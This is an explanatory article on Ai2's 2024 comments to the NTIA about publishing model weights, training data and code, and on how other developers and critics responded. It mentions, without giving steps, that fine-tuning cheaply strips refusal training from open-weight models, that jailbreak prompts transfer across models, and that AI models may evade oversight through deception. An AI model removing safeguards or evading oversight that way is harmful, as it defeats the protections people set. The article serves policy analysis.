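# Ai2's 2024 Comments to the NTIA on Openly Released Model Weights

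## What did the US government ask about open model weights in 2024?

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency in the US Department of Commerce that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, asked the public what the government should do about powerful AI models that anyone can download. Some developers post a model's weights online, while others keep them on their own servers. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its output for a given input. The NTIA had to report to the President on the benefits and risks to the country of posting weights, and on whether the government should step in. By early April, the NTIA (2024) had received 332 written comments.

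One of them came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, then written AI2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded it in 2014, according to Ai2's *About us* page. GeekWire reported that it had about 200 staff when its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down in 2026. Ai2 had released its OLMo language model with the training data and code in February 2024, and in March it argued for full openness in its comments to the NTIA.

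### What changes when weights are public

A language model uses a very long series of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a user's question, into an output. To train the model, the developer runs it on many examples (for large language models, trillions of word fragments called tokens) while an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the developer's goal. The NTIA (2024) pointed out when it announced the consultation that a person who has the finished weights does not need to train the model from scratch.

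A developer can keep a model's weights private and still let people use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. The developer then sees the requests, can filter them, and can close accounts. The NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a July report to the President, describes three ways in which publishing the weights ends this control.

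Once a model's weights are public, anyone can modify it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples, such as text in a language missing from the original data. Without any new data, users can also shrink a model by storing its weights at lower precision or deleting some of them, or merge several models into one. All of these methods take far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. But users can also remove safeguards this way. If a developer has trained a model to refuse certain requests, those refusals depend on the weights, so a user can train them away and share the altered copy.

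The developer also can't take the model back. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can delete a file, but people who have already downloaded it can keep sharing it elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI didn't even have a central copy to delete when it published its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another.

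People can also run the model on their own computers or on rented ones. For a hospital or a bank, this is a large part of the appeal, since no patient records or account details have to reach the developer. But it also means the developer can't see when someone misuses the model. Large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can receive a legal demand to take a model down, while a small model may run on a private machine that no authority knows about.

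Closed models are vulnerable too. Users "jailbreak" them with cleverly worded prompts, and some developers allow fine-tuning through an API, which can also weaken safeguards. But according to the NTIA, the developer of a closed model can respond, for instance by moderating the data that users send or by mixing safety examples into their fine-tuning. Those countermeasures do not work reliably on a model that people have downloaded.

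### Degrees of openness

A developer can release more than a model's weights. Training data is the material the model learned from, and outsiders can use it to check, for example, whether it included the questions on a test the model passed. Training code is the software that turned the data into weights. Someone with the data, the code and enough computers can try to repeat the training. Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the weights saved partway through training, which help researchers study when a model develops an ability or a bias. Evaluation code lets others rerun the developer's tests. Documentation can include a model card, which describes a model's technical details, intended uses and test results, or a data sheet, which describes how the developer put the dataset together. A developer can publish such documentation while keeping everything else closed.

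Developers also choose who gets access, and when. Under structured access, selected users work with a model under controls. The NTIA's example is a developer that gives weights to vetted researchers but not to the general public. In a staged release, the developer widens access over weeks, months or sometimes years, so that problems can show up at one stage before the next begins. Some licences forbid particular uses, although such terms are hard to enforce. A company may also publish a base model and build a closed consumer product on top of it.

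"Open" can mean very different things. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, even if the developer withholds everything else. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and evaluation code. Ai2 still releases fully open models. It describes *Olmo 3*, from November 2025, as a release of the "entire model flow" with traceability back to the training data, and it began another series of fully open releases in the last week of November 2026.

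### The executive order behind the consultation

The NTIA asked about open model weights because President Joe Biden had ordered a public consultation on them. On 30 October 2023 he signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies instructions on AI. Section 4.6 gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of the NTIA, until late July 2024 (270 days) to consult the public and then report to the President with policy recommendations (*Executive Order 14110*, 2023). The consultation had to cover the risks when people fine-tune published models or remove their safeguards, the benefits for innovation and research, including AI safety research, and the voluntary, regulatory and international ways to manage those risks and benefits.

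The instruction applied to one class of system, the "dual-use foundation model". To fall within the class, a model has to meet every part of a definition. Its training data is broad; it generally uses self-supervision, meaning that it learns from raw data without human labels; it has at least tens of billions of parameters; it is applicable across a wide range of contexts; and it performs at a high level, or would after easy modification, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety. The order gives three examples of such dangers:

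- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

Safeguards against these uses do not exempt a model from the definition. This matters most for open-weight models, because any competent user can remove the safeguards.

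The order's size condition, "at least tens of billions" of parameters, is imprecise, and in practice the NTIA treated models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as outside its remit. It called this a limitation of its report because many capable open-weight models were smaller than that, and because better designs and training methods keep allowing small models to match what once took a large one. Parameter count is therefore a poor measure of danger, and it gets worse each year. The order also contains a separate threshold based on computing power, which required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This threshold did not affect whether a developer could publish weights.

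President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as NOTUS noted. In another order, printed in the Federal Register (2025) that month, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one. The NTIA had delivered its report six months earlier.

### The request for comment

A request for comment is a notice in which a US agency asks the public questions before it reports or makes rules. The NTIA announced its request on open model weights on 21 February 2024 and published it in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February. People had thirty days, until 27 March, to respond. The request contained nine numbered questions and 39 lettered parts, and commenters could skip any of them and raise other issues.

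In the background section, the agency credited "large, publicly-available models" from Ai2, Google, Meta, Stability AI, Mistral and EleutherAI with fostering a more open ecosystem. Some of these developers publish little beyond their weights, while others publish nearly everything. The agency's term "open foundation model" didn't distinguish between them. It covered any dual-use foundation model with widely available weights, whether or not the data and code were also available.

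The NTIA first asked how to define "open" and "widely available", since it found no clear definition or consensus for either. It asked whether the definition should depend on how many parties hold the weights and, if so, whether the threshold should be 10,000 organisations, a million, or open publication. A low threshold could cover a developer who shares weights with a large group of vetted researchers, while a high one could miss weights that have already spread too far for anyone to control. The agency also asked how long an open-weight model usually takes to match a closed one. If a dangerous ability appeared first in a closed model, a government could have roughly that long to prepare before it reached the public.

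Questions 2 and 3 asked about the risks and benefits of public weights compared with closed models. The listed risks included privacy, discrimination, and threats to infrastructure and democracy, and the listed benefits included competition, scientific research, and national security. Part 2a asked how the risks change when the training data or source code is "simultaneously widely available", and part 3e asked the same about the benefits. Both parts mattered a good deal to a developer like Ai2. Question 4 asked about any other component whose release would change the balance of risks and benefits.

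Publishing training data along with model weights could have both benefits and risks. In the background section, the NTIA noted that scientists have long shared the data and code others need to reproduce a result, which counts in favour of releasing more. It also reported an argument that open-weight models help people attack closed ones because both kinds are trained on similar data. As evidence, it cited a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues, who found that prompts designed to draw objectionable content out of some language models also worked on others, including ChatGPT, Bard and Claude as well as open-weight models. If similar training data is part of the reason, publishing the data might make such attacks easier to build, but it might also help researchers work out why they succeed.

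In part 5f, the NTIA asked which parts of a model have to be available, and to whom, before anyone can evaluate it, certify it or "red-team" it (attack it deliberately to find its flaws). Other parts of question 5 covered safeguards and whether anyone can regain control of weights that have got out. Question 6 covered law and business, including the lessons of open-source software and the confusion caused by incompatible licences. In question 7, the agency asked what role the US government should have in supporting or restricting the availability of weights, whether hosting services such as Hugging Face should refuse models that fail some safety standard, and whether particular people or organisations should be denied access. In question 8, it asked whether a computing threshold like the one in the order would remain useful, and in question 9 it invited comments on anything it had missed.

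The order limited the consultation to dual-use foundation models, but the NTIA said it was also interested in models outside that definition, so developers of smaller models had a reason to reply.

### Marginal risk

The comparison in question 2 is about marginal risk, which is the risk that open release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already pose. Suppose an open-weight model explains how a certain poison acts on the body, and the same answer is on the first page of search results. The information may be dangerous, but the model has not added to the danger, so a ban on publishing its weights would not reduce it. If the model could instead talk a novice through a laboratory step that neither a search engine nor a closed model would explain, that extra help would count as marginal risk.

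Commenters generally agreed with the NTIA that this was the right way to frame the problem, and the agency later turned the idea into a three-part test. The approach is appealing because it stops a government from restricting open-weight models more harshly than other systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks. However, a poorly chosen baseline can make an unsafe release seem acceptable. The NTIA cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

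The same reasoning applies to benefits, and it can also be applied to data and code. A developer who publishes everything has to show what the data and code add once the weights are public, both for researchers and for someone who means harm.

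## What was Ai2's case for releasing data and code as well as weights?

Searches have not found the text of Ai2's March 2024 comment, but the institute had stated its position to the US government at least twice in the preceding months. On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed the executive order, Ai2 answered the US Copyright Office's questions about AI training in its *Response to Notice of Inquiry and Request for Comments* (2023). Soon afterwards its chief executive, Farhadi, gave a written statement to a Senate forum on transparency and copyright in AI. In February 2024 Ai2 acted on the same position by releasing OLMo.

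### What Ai2 meant by "open"

Farhadi described open and closed as a spectrum. A model is more open if outsiders can access its components, inspect and modify it, and learn how the developer built it. He reserved the word "open" for a model released in full, with its training data, weights, training configurations, evaluations and documentation. He called a model closed if its developer withholds what outsiders need to learn how it was built and how it works, or bars access to its core components. Read literally, this definition makes an open-weight model with secret training data closed.

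In the copyright submission, Ai2 gave five reasons for releasing data and code as well as weights. Researchers need a model's full details to solve technical problems with ethical consequences, such as how to watermark its output or remove personal information. Outside auditors need them to find risks, and scientists need them to repeat and build on earlier work. Training costs millions of dollars, so universities, government agencies and nonprofits depend on others sharing their models. Without open models, policymakers have to rely on whatever companies choose to disclose.

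Some of these reasons support releasing weights more than releasing data. A university that can't afford to train a model gets most of what it needs from the finished weights. Farhadi's main example of the benefits of openness was ELMo, a language model from 2018. He said Ai2 had shared ELMo's recipe, evaluation results, weights and code, and that other people then built much better models by addressing its limitations. He did not list the training text among the things shared.

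The case for releasing data is much stronger for audits and reproducing results, where the training text is itself the evidence. Farhadi went further and said researchers could make no progress on explaining why a closed model produces a particular output. That is too strong if "closed" includes open-weight models with secret data, since anyone with the weights can examine the model's internal calculations.

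Farhadi asked Congress for public investment in computing power, data and especially evaluation, for better public education about AI, and for incentives to develop models openly, including "reasonable protections for model developers". The request for protections was closely tied to copyright. Ai2 had told the Copyright Office that much or most of its training data was copyrighted, and that it could not identify every author of more than five billion documents. It cited a survey of public-domain and permissively licensed text that had found 228 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what Ai2 had collected. It therefore asked the Copyright Office or Congress to affirm that training on copyrighted material is presumptively fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Farhadi complained that existing law discouraged openness, because people who find their own work in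 a published dataset may conclude that the developer broke the law, a problem developers avoid by keeping their datasets secret.

### The first OLMo release

On 1 February 2024, Ai2 released four versions of a 7-billion-parameter model and one 1-billion-parameter model, each trained on at least two trillion tokens, according to its paper *OLMo* (2024). Along with the weights, Ai2 released the training data, the code that produced that data, the training code and logs, the evaluation code, and more than 500 intermediate checkpoints for each base model. In Ai2's tests, the 7-billion-parameter model roughly matched Meta's Llama 2 of the same size on many reading and text-generation tasks, but scored slightly lower on question-answering tests such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

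The training data came from Dolma, a text dataset that Ai2 had published in August 2023. In its copyright submission, Ai2 broke the dataset down by source:

| Source | Kind of text | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Web pages | 4,600 | 2,415 |
| C4 | Web pages | 364 | 175 |
| The Stack | Computer code | 236 | 430 |
| peS2o | Academic papers | 38.8 | 57 |
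| Project Gutenberg | Books | 0.052 | 4.8 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | Encyclopedia articles and textbooks | 6.1 | 3.6 |

Web pages account for about 84% of the tokens. Nearly all of this text was already online. Ai2 collected and filtered it, removed duplicates, and published the result in a form other people could train on.

Ai2 released the code, weights and checkpoints under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use them for any purpose, but it released the Dolma dataset under its own ImpACT licence. The data sheet, *Dolma* (2023), classed the dataset as a "medium risk artifact", and Farhadi told the Senate forum that the licence included restrictions on use. To download the data from Hugging Face, people had to accept the terms and give their name, organisation, location, email address and intended use, as the access form on Ai2's *Dolma* page shows. Access was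 then automatic. Ai2 had a record of who said they wanted the data but did not vet them, so this was much less restrictive than structured access.

Ai2 dropped these conditions on 15 April 2024, nineteen days after the NTIA's deadline for comments. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) explained that researchers had found unexpected uses for Dolma, such as predicting what data closed models might have been trained on, and needed a more flexible licence. The new licence, ODC-BY, lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the dataset if they credit it.

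When Ai2 wrote to the NTIA, it restricted how people could use its data but not its weights. This is a strange arrangement if the aim is to prevent misuse, because the weights provide a working model, while training one on the three trillion tokens of data requires a very large amount of expensive computing. It is also hard to reconcile with Farhadi's statement that Ai2 used the ImpACT licence for both models and datasets "when possible". Nathan Lambert, an Ai2 researcher, wrote on his site Interconnects that the combination was close to open-source machine learning, though people were still debating what that meant.

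The change of licence probably reduced safety only slightly. Ai2 had told the Copyright Office that there was "no clear or agreed method to enforce such restrictions", and that going to court would not do enough to deter harm. But in the same submission it had proposed that courts look more favourably on developers who release their work under a responsible-use licence with enforceable terms, and six months later its own dataset no longer had such a licence.

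### What researchers can do with the data and code

If a model gives a dangerously wrong dose for a drug, a researcher who has only the weights can reproduce the error, test different wordings of the question, and look at which parts of the network are active. If she also has the training data, she can search it for the drug's name and the wrong figure, and read the documents that contain both. She might find that dozens of web pages copied the figure from a single forum post, which would give her a plausible source for the error and specific documents to remove before the next training run.

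However, a matching passage does not prove where the model got the figure. The model may have picked it up from other text or produced it by mixing up two drugs. Ai2 made a similar point to the Copyright Office while defending the use of copyrighted material, saying that the effect of a single item on a model's training "cannot be directly traced" and is minimal. This limits Ai2's case for openness but does not contradict it. Open data lets people find text that resembles an output, but they need further experiments to learn whether that text caused it.

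Published data also helps people check test scores. If the questions in a test were in the training data, a model can get them right from memory, and its score overstates how well it would do on new questions. Take an invented case with OLMo 7B and a test of 1,000 questions:

1. The model answers 620 questions correctly, a score of 62%.
2. A researcher searches the training data for the wording of each question and finds 200 of them there, together with their answers.
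3. She scores the two groups separately. The model gets 180 of the 200 leaked questions right (90%), but only 440 of the other 800 (55%).
4. The leaked questions might simply be easier, so she turns to the checkpoints. Ai2 saved one every 1,000 training steps, or roughly every four billion tokens. From the data and the training code she works out when the model read each leaked question, then tests the checkpoints just before and just after.
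5. If the model suddenly improves on those questions after reading them, and doesn't improve on equally hard questions that never leaked, memorisation is the likely explanation. The 55% is then the better guide to how it would do on new material.

With the weights alone, she might still suspect a leak if the model could complete a question from its opening words, but she couldn't count the leaked questions or date them.

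Searching training data for the exact wording of test questions misses paraphrased copies. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes a study in which Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that such copies can also inflate apparent progress. The study illustrates Ai2's argument well because the researchers had to know both what text the model was trained on and how its performance changed during training.

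The most demanding use is to retrain the model with one change. For instance, to find out what computer code contributes to a model's reasoning, a researcher could replace the code in Dolma with the same amount of web text, keep every other setting the same, and compare the two models. Replacing the code is better than deleting it, because deletion would also leave the model with less training data. Unlike a search, this kind of experiment can show cause and effect. Ai2 listed it among the reasons for the OLMo release, as a way of "understanding the specific impact of certain subsets of pretraining data".

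Few people can afford to repeat a full training run, though. Ai2 estimated that one can cost millions of dollars, so most academic groups would have to work with something like the 1-billion-parameter model, or start from a late checkpoint and change only the last part of the training. Publishing data and code gives everyone permission to rerun the experiment but not the computers to do it, which is presumably why Farhadi also asked for public investment in them.

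### Does a small model support the release of large ones?

OLMo 7B was too small to meet the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, the kind the President had asked about, so its release did not show what happens when a developer publishes everything about such a model. The day after the release, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote in *Open Language Models (OLMos) and the LLM landscape* that a 65-billion-parameter version was on the way, and Ai2 (2024) mentioned an "upcoming 70 billion parameter model" in its May newsletter. A model of either size would meet the order's size condition, but might not meet the rest of its definition.

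The first OLMo release showed that a developer could publish all of a competitive small model, and that researchers would use the parts. It gave much weaker evidence about the safety of releasing a model ten times the size, and Ai2's own account of how models improve weakens that evidence further. Ai2 told the Copyright Office that many of a model's "emergent capabilities" come from its large number of parameters, and gave the example of GPT-3 and GPT-4, whose bar exam results it put at 10% and 90%. If abilities can change that much from one model to the next, a harmless release at 7 billion parameters is weak evidence that one at 70 billion would also be harmless.

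A better argument for releasing a large OLMo would be that it adds little marginal risk. Meta had already published the weights of Llama 2 70B, so an OLMo of similar size and ability would give people seeking to misuse it little they did not already have. But this argument holds only while Ai2 trails other open developers. If Ai2 published the most capable open-weight model, it would have no comparable earlier release to point to and would have to test the model for dangerous abilities directly.

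Small models aren't necessarily safe either. Evo, a model trained on DNA, also has 7 billion parameters. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the NTIA that within a month of Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. By May 2024, Ai2 had also made its own 7-billion-parameter model more capable by improving the data, training in two stages and changing the design.

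### Do the data and code help people who mean harm?

The original training data is of very little help to someone who wants to strip the safeguards from an existing model. The NTIA cited research in which fine-tuning removed the safety features of Llama 2-Chat 13B, a model with public weights, for less than $200. OLMo's base models had no safety training to remove, because Ai2 added it only to separate, adapted versions.

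Some developers try to make a model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. If they publish the data and the filtering code, other people can see exactly what is missing. But as the Evo case suggests, someone who has the weights and wants to misuse the model can already fine-tune it on the missing material, so knowing what was left out does little more than save them some time.

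The data and code are most useful to an organisation that wants to build its own model from scratch. It would get a tested recipe and a cleaned dataset, and could train without any of the developer's precautions. But an organisation with the money and computing power to do this could also download Common Crawl and hire engineers. So full release probably saves work for a capable government or company more than it helps a lone criminal. The amount of work saved would depend on how far the published methods were ahead of what was already widely known, and in early 2024 OLMo's design followed recent published work fairly closely.

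Publishing a dataset can also cause harm unrelated to building models. Web pages contain names, addresses and abuse, and a searchable copy makes them easier to find. Ai2 said it had removed personal information and hateful content from Dolma with the tools available, but admitted that "the technology is not perfect". It also offered people a way to have their data removed. Such removals can change later versions of the dataset, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

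Ai2 generally responded to concerns about misuse by arguing that secrecy does not make a model safe. Farhadi told the senators that "closed and safe are not synonyms" and that safety research depends on transparency. In the copyright submission, Ai2 added that filtering data and using responsible licences can reduce harm, and that researchers need open models and datasets to invent better protections. This is a good answer to the view that closed models are safe by default, but a weaker one to the NTIA's question about marginal risk, because an untrustworthy closed model can still be easier to control than an open one.

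Ai2 had itself listed such controls for the Copyright Office, including blocking particular requests, monitoring use and watermarking output. The benefits it described may well outweigh the loss of these controls for a model like OLMo 7B, but Ai2 did not explain in either statement how to tell when a stronger model's benefits would no longer outweigh that loss.

### Ai2's position since 2024

In March 2025, while the Trump White House was preparing an AI Action Plan, Ai2 (2025) summarised its advice in two recommendations. The government should fund an open ecosystem in which many kinds of institution share models, data and code, and it should avoid "future burdensome requirements on open-source AI". The first recommendation continued Farhadi's 2023 request, but the second changed the emphasis. Farhadi had warned against premature rules on explainability but had also called "thoughtful regulation"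 essential to getting developers' incentives right. In its 2025 summary, Ai2 warned that over-regulation would send breakthroughs overseas and did not discuss misuse.

Ai2 says more about the difference between releasing weights and full release in the July 2026 post. It credits open-weight models with giving organisations more choice and making them less dependent on any one supplier, and argues that researchers also need the data, code and checkpoints to check a developer's claims about safety and reliability. It also worries that American researchers increasingly rely on capable open models from abroad.

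Besides the work on paraphrased test questions, Ai2 cites research at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins on demographic bias in clinical uses of AI, and on whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on. Another group, from the University of Texas at Austin, Northeastern and the MD Anderson Cancer Center, used Olmo 3 and infini-gram, Ai2's tool for searching very large collections of text, to study how models reason about drug names.

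Ai2 writes that a fully open model was "essential" in all of these cases. This is easy to believe for the studies of knowledge dates and paraphrased questions, since both compare a model's behaviour with its training data. Research on clinical bias doesn't always need the data. Anyone with access to a model can measure whether it treats two groups of patients differently, though the training text becomes important when they want to know why.

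## How did other developers and their critics answer?

Most of the developers that the NTIA quoted in its July 2024 report opposed restricting open weights. Fewer argued, as Ai2 did, that developers should also release their data and code. A company can hold the first view without the second. Meta, for example, published the weights of Llama 2 but not its training data.

The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises 31 of the comments and gives the total as 362, while the NTIA counted 332. Neither organisation explains the difference.

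It is unclear whether Anthropic commented. Anthropic is not among the commenters that the NTIA quoted or the Open Source Initiative listed, but neither is Ai2, which did comment. The NTIA did cite Anthropic's September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of a developer's own framework for managing risk.

### Where the developers stood

Hugging Face answered nearly all of the NTIA's questions in a 20-page submission. The NTIA and the Open Source Initiative quoted only a few sentences from most other companies, so "not quoted" in the table does not mean a company had no view.

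| Developer | Interest | Restrict open weights? | Release more than weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Publishes Llama's weights | Judge marginal risk first | Not quoted |
| Google | Sells closed models and publishes smaller open-weight ones | Weigh benefits against risks such as deepfakes and disinformation | Not quoted, but sees openness as a gradient |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's partner; sells cloud computing for open and closed models | Judge marginal risk, and limit the harm to open-source research | Not quoted |
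| OpenAI | Sells access to closed models | No ban proposed in the quoted passages, but public weights would stop it cutting off attackers | Not quoted |
| IBM | Sells AI software and services | Protect open development | Yes, "many of the technical resources" for building AI |
| Stability AI | Publishes weights of image and language models | Support both open and closed developers | Not quoted |
| EleutherAI | Nonprofit that publishes models and data | No, the cost is high and the benefit small | Yes, training data can reveal that a model is unsafe for a particular use |
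| Hugging Face | Hosts other people's models and datasets | Target harmful uses of all models | Yes, data and details of training and deployment |
| Databricks | Sells data and AI tools to businesses; trained the open-weight model DBRX | No, "even at the frontier level" | Yes, code makes evaluation more transparent |
| Ai2 (2023 statements) | Nonprofit that publishes fully open models | Gave no point at which to restrict them | Yes, data, code and evaluations |

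### Should the government restrict open weights?

Databricks argued most plainly against restriction. It said the benefits of open models substantially outweighed their marginal risks, and that a ban posed the biggest risks because it would hurt competition, science and transparency. According to the Open Source Initiative, Databricks wanted regulators to focus on consumer products and high-risk uses, and to place the obligations on whoever deploys a model. This would suit Databricks, because much of the compliance work would fall on its customers. A bank that uses a model to approve loans would probably follow such rules, but they would do little to stop deliberate misuse by, for example, a hacker running a private copy.

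Meta asked the government to judge open models by their marginal risk and to agree on common standards for testing them. It also argued that wide use of American open models served the national interest. Its position allows restrictions if someone shows that a model adds a serious risk, but lets Meta keep publishing models until then.

OpenAI said that keeping its model weights private had helped it and Microsoft find and disrupt several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. It argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware, and OpenAI could not have stopped them.

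The NTIA instead concluded from the same case that attackers may choose closed models even when open ones are available, because the hackers had used closed ones. The case also counts against Hugging Face's prediction that governments wanting AI for attacks would probably build their own, since at least some state-backed groups used a commercial product.

Closing a hacker's account achieves little if the hacker can download an equally good model the next day. OpenAI's argument is therefore strongest for models well ahead of any with public weights, which are the models Databricks wanted developers to be free to release. In the passages the NTIA quoted, OpenAI wrote that developers should take more care over releases as models become more powerful, but it did not call for a ban. It also wrote that scholars disagreed about how likely catastrophic risks were and how soon they might arise.

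OpenAI also had a commercial reason to stress the benefits of control, since it sells access to closed models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned the NTIA about AI companies that exaggerate the risks of open models to protect themselves from competition. The firm had a commercial interest too, since it invests in AI start-ups, many of which save money by building on open models.

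The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, made the clearest call for restriction. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended better forecasting of when highly capable AI might arrive, and restrictions to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The restrictions depend heavily on the forecasting, because they have to be in place before a developer publishes the weights.

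Others wanted precautions short of a ban. In 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security did not recommend export controls on open models, but it thought the risk from biologically capable ones was grave enough for the government to have controls ready. Anthony Barrett, who studies AI risk management, recommended a staged release because users can fairly easily remove the safeguards from a model with public weights. Developers would publish the weights only if no substantial harm had emerged over a long enough period. RAND, a policy research organisation, suggested structured access as a way to keep many of the benefits of openness with less risk.

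These alternatives are harder for some developers than for others. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University noted that academic laboratories make most AI tools for biological design and usually share them openly. Many of these laboratories lack the time, money and equipment to run an online service instead. A rule written with OpenAI or Meta in mind could lead a small laboratory to stop sharing its model.

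The Center for Democracy & Technology, Mozilla and the Abundance Institute also raised a constitutional objection, arguing that the First Amendment may protect the publication of weights, as some courts have held that it protects source code. The Abundance Institute reasoned that weights communicate information to a computer, much as compiled software does. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein disputed this in *Lawfare* in April 2024, arguing that there is no general right to distribute weights.

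### How much misuse do open weights add?

Several commenters drew on *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), in which Sayash Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk. Here is how the steps apply to fake intimate images of real people, using facts from the NTIA's report:

1. Describe the threat. Someone fine-tunes an image model on ordinary photos of a person and uses it to make realistic fake nudes.
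2. Estimate the risk without open models. Such fakes already existed, but making a realistic one took a good deal of time and skill with photo-editing software.
3. List the existing defences. Online platforms can remove the images, for example.
4. Look for evidence that open models make things worse. A closed provider can block the request, but nobody can block it on a private copy, and researchers have documented a large increase in these images since open image models appeared.
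5. Ask how easily the defences could adapt. People can now make abusive images faster than platforms and the police can deal with them.
6. State what is uncertain. The fake images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model, so restricting open weights would not end the problem.

Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, told the NTIA that offenders were already using open models to make abuse images of real children. This evidence points to a marginal risk from open models.

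The evidence is much weaker for cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that hackers already have free tools such as Metasploit and may not think it worth their time to rebuild their methods around a language model.

The paper considered seven kinds of misuse: targeted phishing, other cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice cloning, fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It concluded that for several of these, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, existing research was not good enough to establish how much risk open models added.

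That finding describes the state of the research and does not show that the risk is small. GitHub, Microsoft's software-hosting platform, said the available evidence did not justify government restrictions. Johns Hopkins also cited Kapoor and colleagues, but was more worried about what nobody had tested. None of the small studies of biological risk had examined a large model deliberately trained on relevant material, such as the virology literature. Johns Hopkins also knew of no published test of how much tools like Evo would help someone design a weapon.

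Agreement on marginal risk did not settle who had to produce the evidence. The International Center for Law & Economics wanted solid evidence before the government stepped in. Waiting for evidence is reasonable when officials can correct a mistake later, but they can't recall published weights. If developers instead had to prove a model harmless before release, few could publish anything, because no test can rule out every misuse.

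The best-documented harm, fake intimate imagery, comes from image models too small to meet the executive order's definition. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, has 860 million parameters. Hugging Face called such imagery the most serious and pressing risk of new models, and said a developer with moderate resources could train the most worrying models from scratch. A restriction on large language models would not affect these image models.

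### How far behind were open models?

Stability AI told the NTIA that open models were taking less and less time to match closed ones. It said that EleutherAI released GPT-J, an open model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-2, about 28 months after GPT-2. By its count, Meta's Llama 2 70B rivalled GPT-3.5 after about eight months, and Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, surpassed GPT-3.5 after about ten.

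The Center for AI Policy estimated the gap at about a year and a half. Unlearn.AI, which develops AI for clinical trials, suggested six months to a year after OpenAI's releases, and longer in specialised fields.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Stability AI counted how long open developers had taken to catch up with particular closed models. The Center for AI Policy compared the leading open models of early 2024 with the best closed ones. GPT-4, which was a year old by then, doesn't appear in Stability AI's figures. Counting only the models that open developers have already matched makes the gap look shorter, because it leaves out the ones they have yet to match.

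Stability AI's evidence for a shrinking gap is also weak. GPT-2 is a poor starting point because OpenAI released its weights in stages, as Hugging Face mentioned in its submission. The full version was public by November 2019, about nine months after OpenAI announced it and well before GPT-J came out. Without the 28-month figure, Stability AI had only two comparisons, both with the same closed model, which can't show a trend.

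Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI declined to give a general figure. Hugging Face said the figure depended on computing costs, access to training data and the kind of task. Costs were falling. Databricks had reportedly trained DBRX for about $10 million, much less than the first developers of comparable closed models had spent. EleutherAI thought money was the main obstacle for open developers, and warned that a few wealthy backers could withdraw their funding at any time. CSET suggested asking the companies about their models and release plans, although they might refuse to answer.

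Both supporters and opponents of restrictions could cite a short gap between open and closed models. If an open model will match a closed one within eight months, a ban on publishing American weights may gain very little time, especially if the open model comes from Abu Dhabi. But a short gap leaves the government less time to prepare for dangerous abilities that appear first in closed models. Estimates of the gap relied mostly on general performance tests, and an open model that matches GPT-3.5 on these may still be better or worse at helping with a cyberattack.

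### Are weights enough?

Hugging Face gave the fullest answer on data and code. It told the NTIA that a definition of openness should cover at least a model's datasets, the trained model, and how the developer trained and deployed it. It argued that releasing training data, and especially test data, is usually "a net positive from a risk perspective", because outsiders can then look for the source of a model's flaws. It also wanted developers to record how they made their decisions. BigCode, an open project to build a model that writes software, had published its funding, its main design choices, its handling of personal data and what it paid the people who labelled its data.

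The AI Policy and Governance Working Group, made up of researchers and policy specialists, said open models would benefit people most if training data was also widely available and licences were not restrictive. But it accepted that safety and security might sometimes require controlling access to data and code. Uber, which uses AI in its business, considered weights, source code and data all necessary for accountability and for working together to reduce risks. Intel, which sells chips and so gains when more people can build and run models, credited almost all innovation in AI to openly available infrastructure, including information about datasets and model designs.

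EleutherAI had the best evidence that data matters. It cited a study of memorisation, in which a language model repeats passages from its training text word for word. Researchers can't measure this reliably without knowing what was in that text. In an early version of the study, the researchers, some of them at Google, which had its own large models, wrote that they could not have done the work without EleutherAI's public dataset, the Pile, and the models trained on it.

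Public data has also helped expose serious harm. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported known child abuse images in the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.5. He could check because the dataset, a large list of links to images, was public. But the list also made those images easier for others to find.

Hugging Face recognised that privacy and copyright could make it hard to publish data, and suggested more limited forms of access. For instance, the ROOTS search tool lets people search the training text of BLOOM, a multilingual open model, without downloading the whole dataset. This may be enough to find out whether a model has seen a particular document, but not to run the retraining experiments that Ai2 wanted to make possible.

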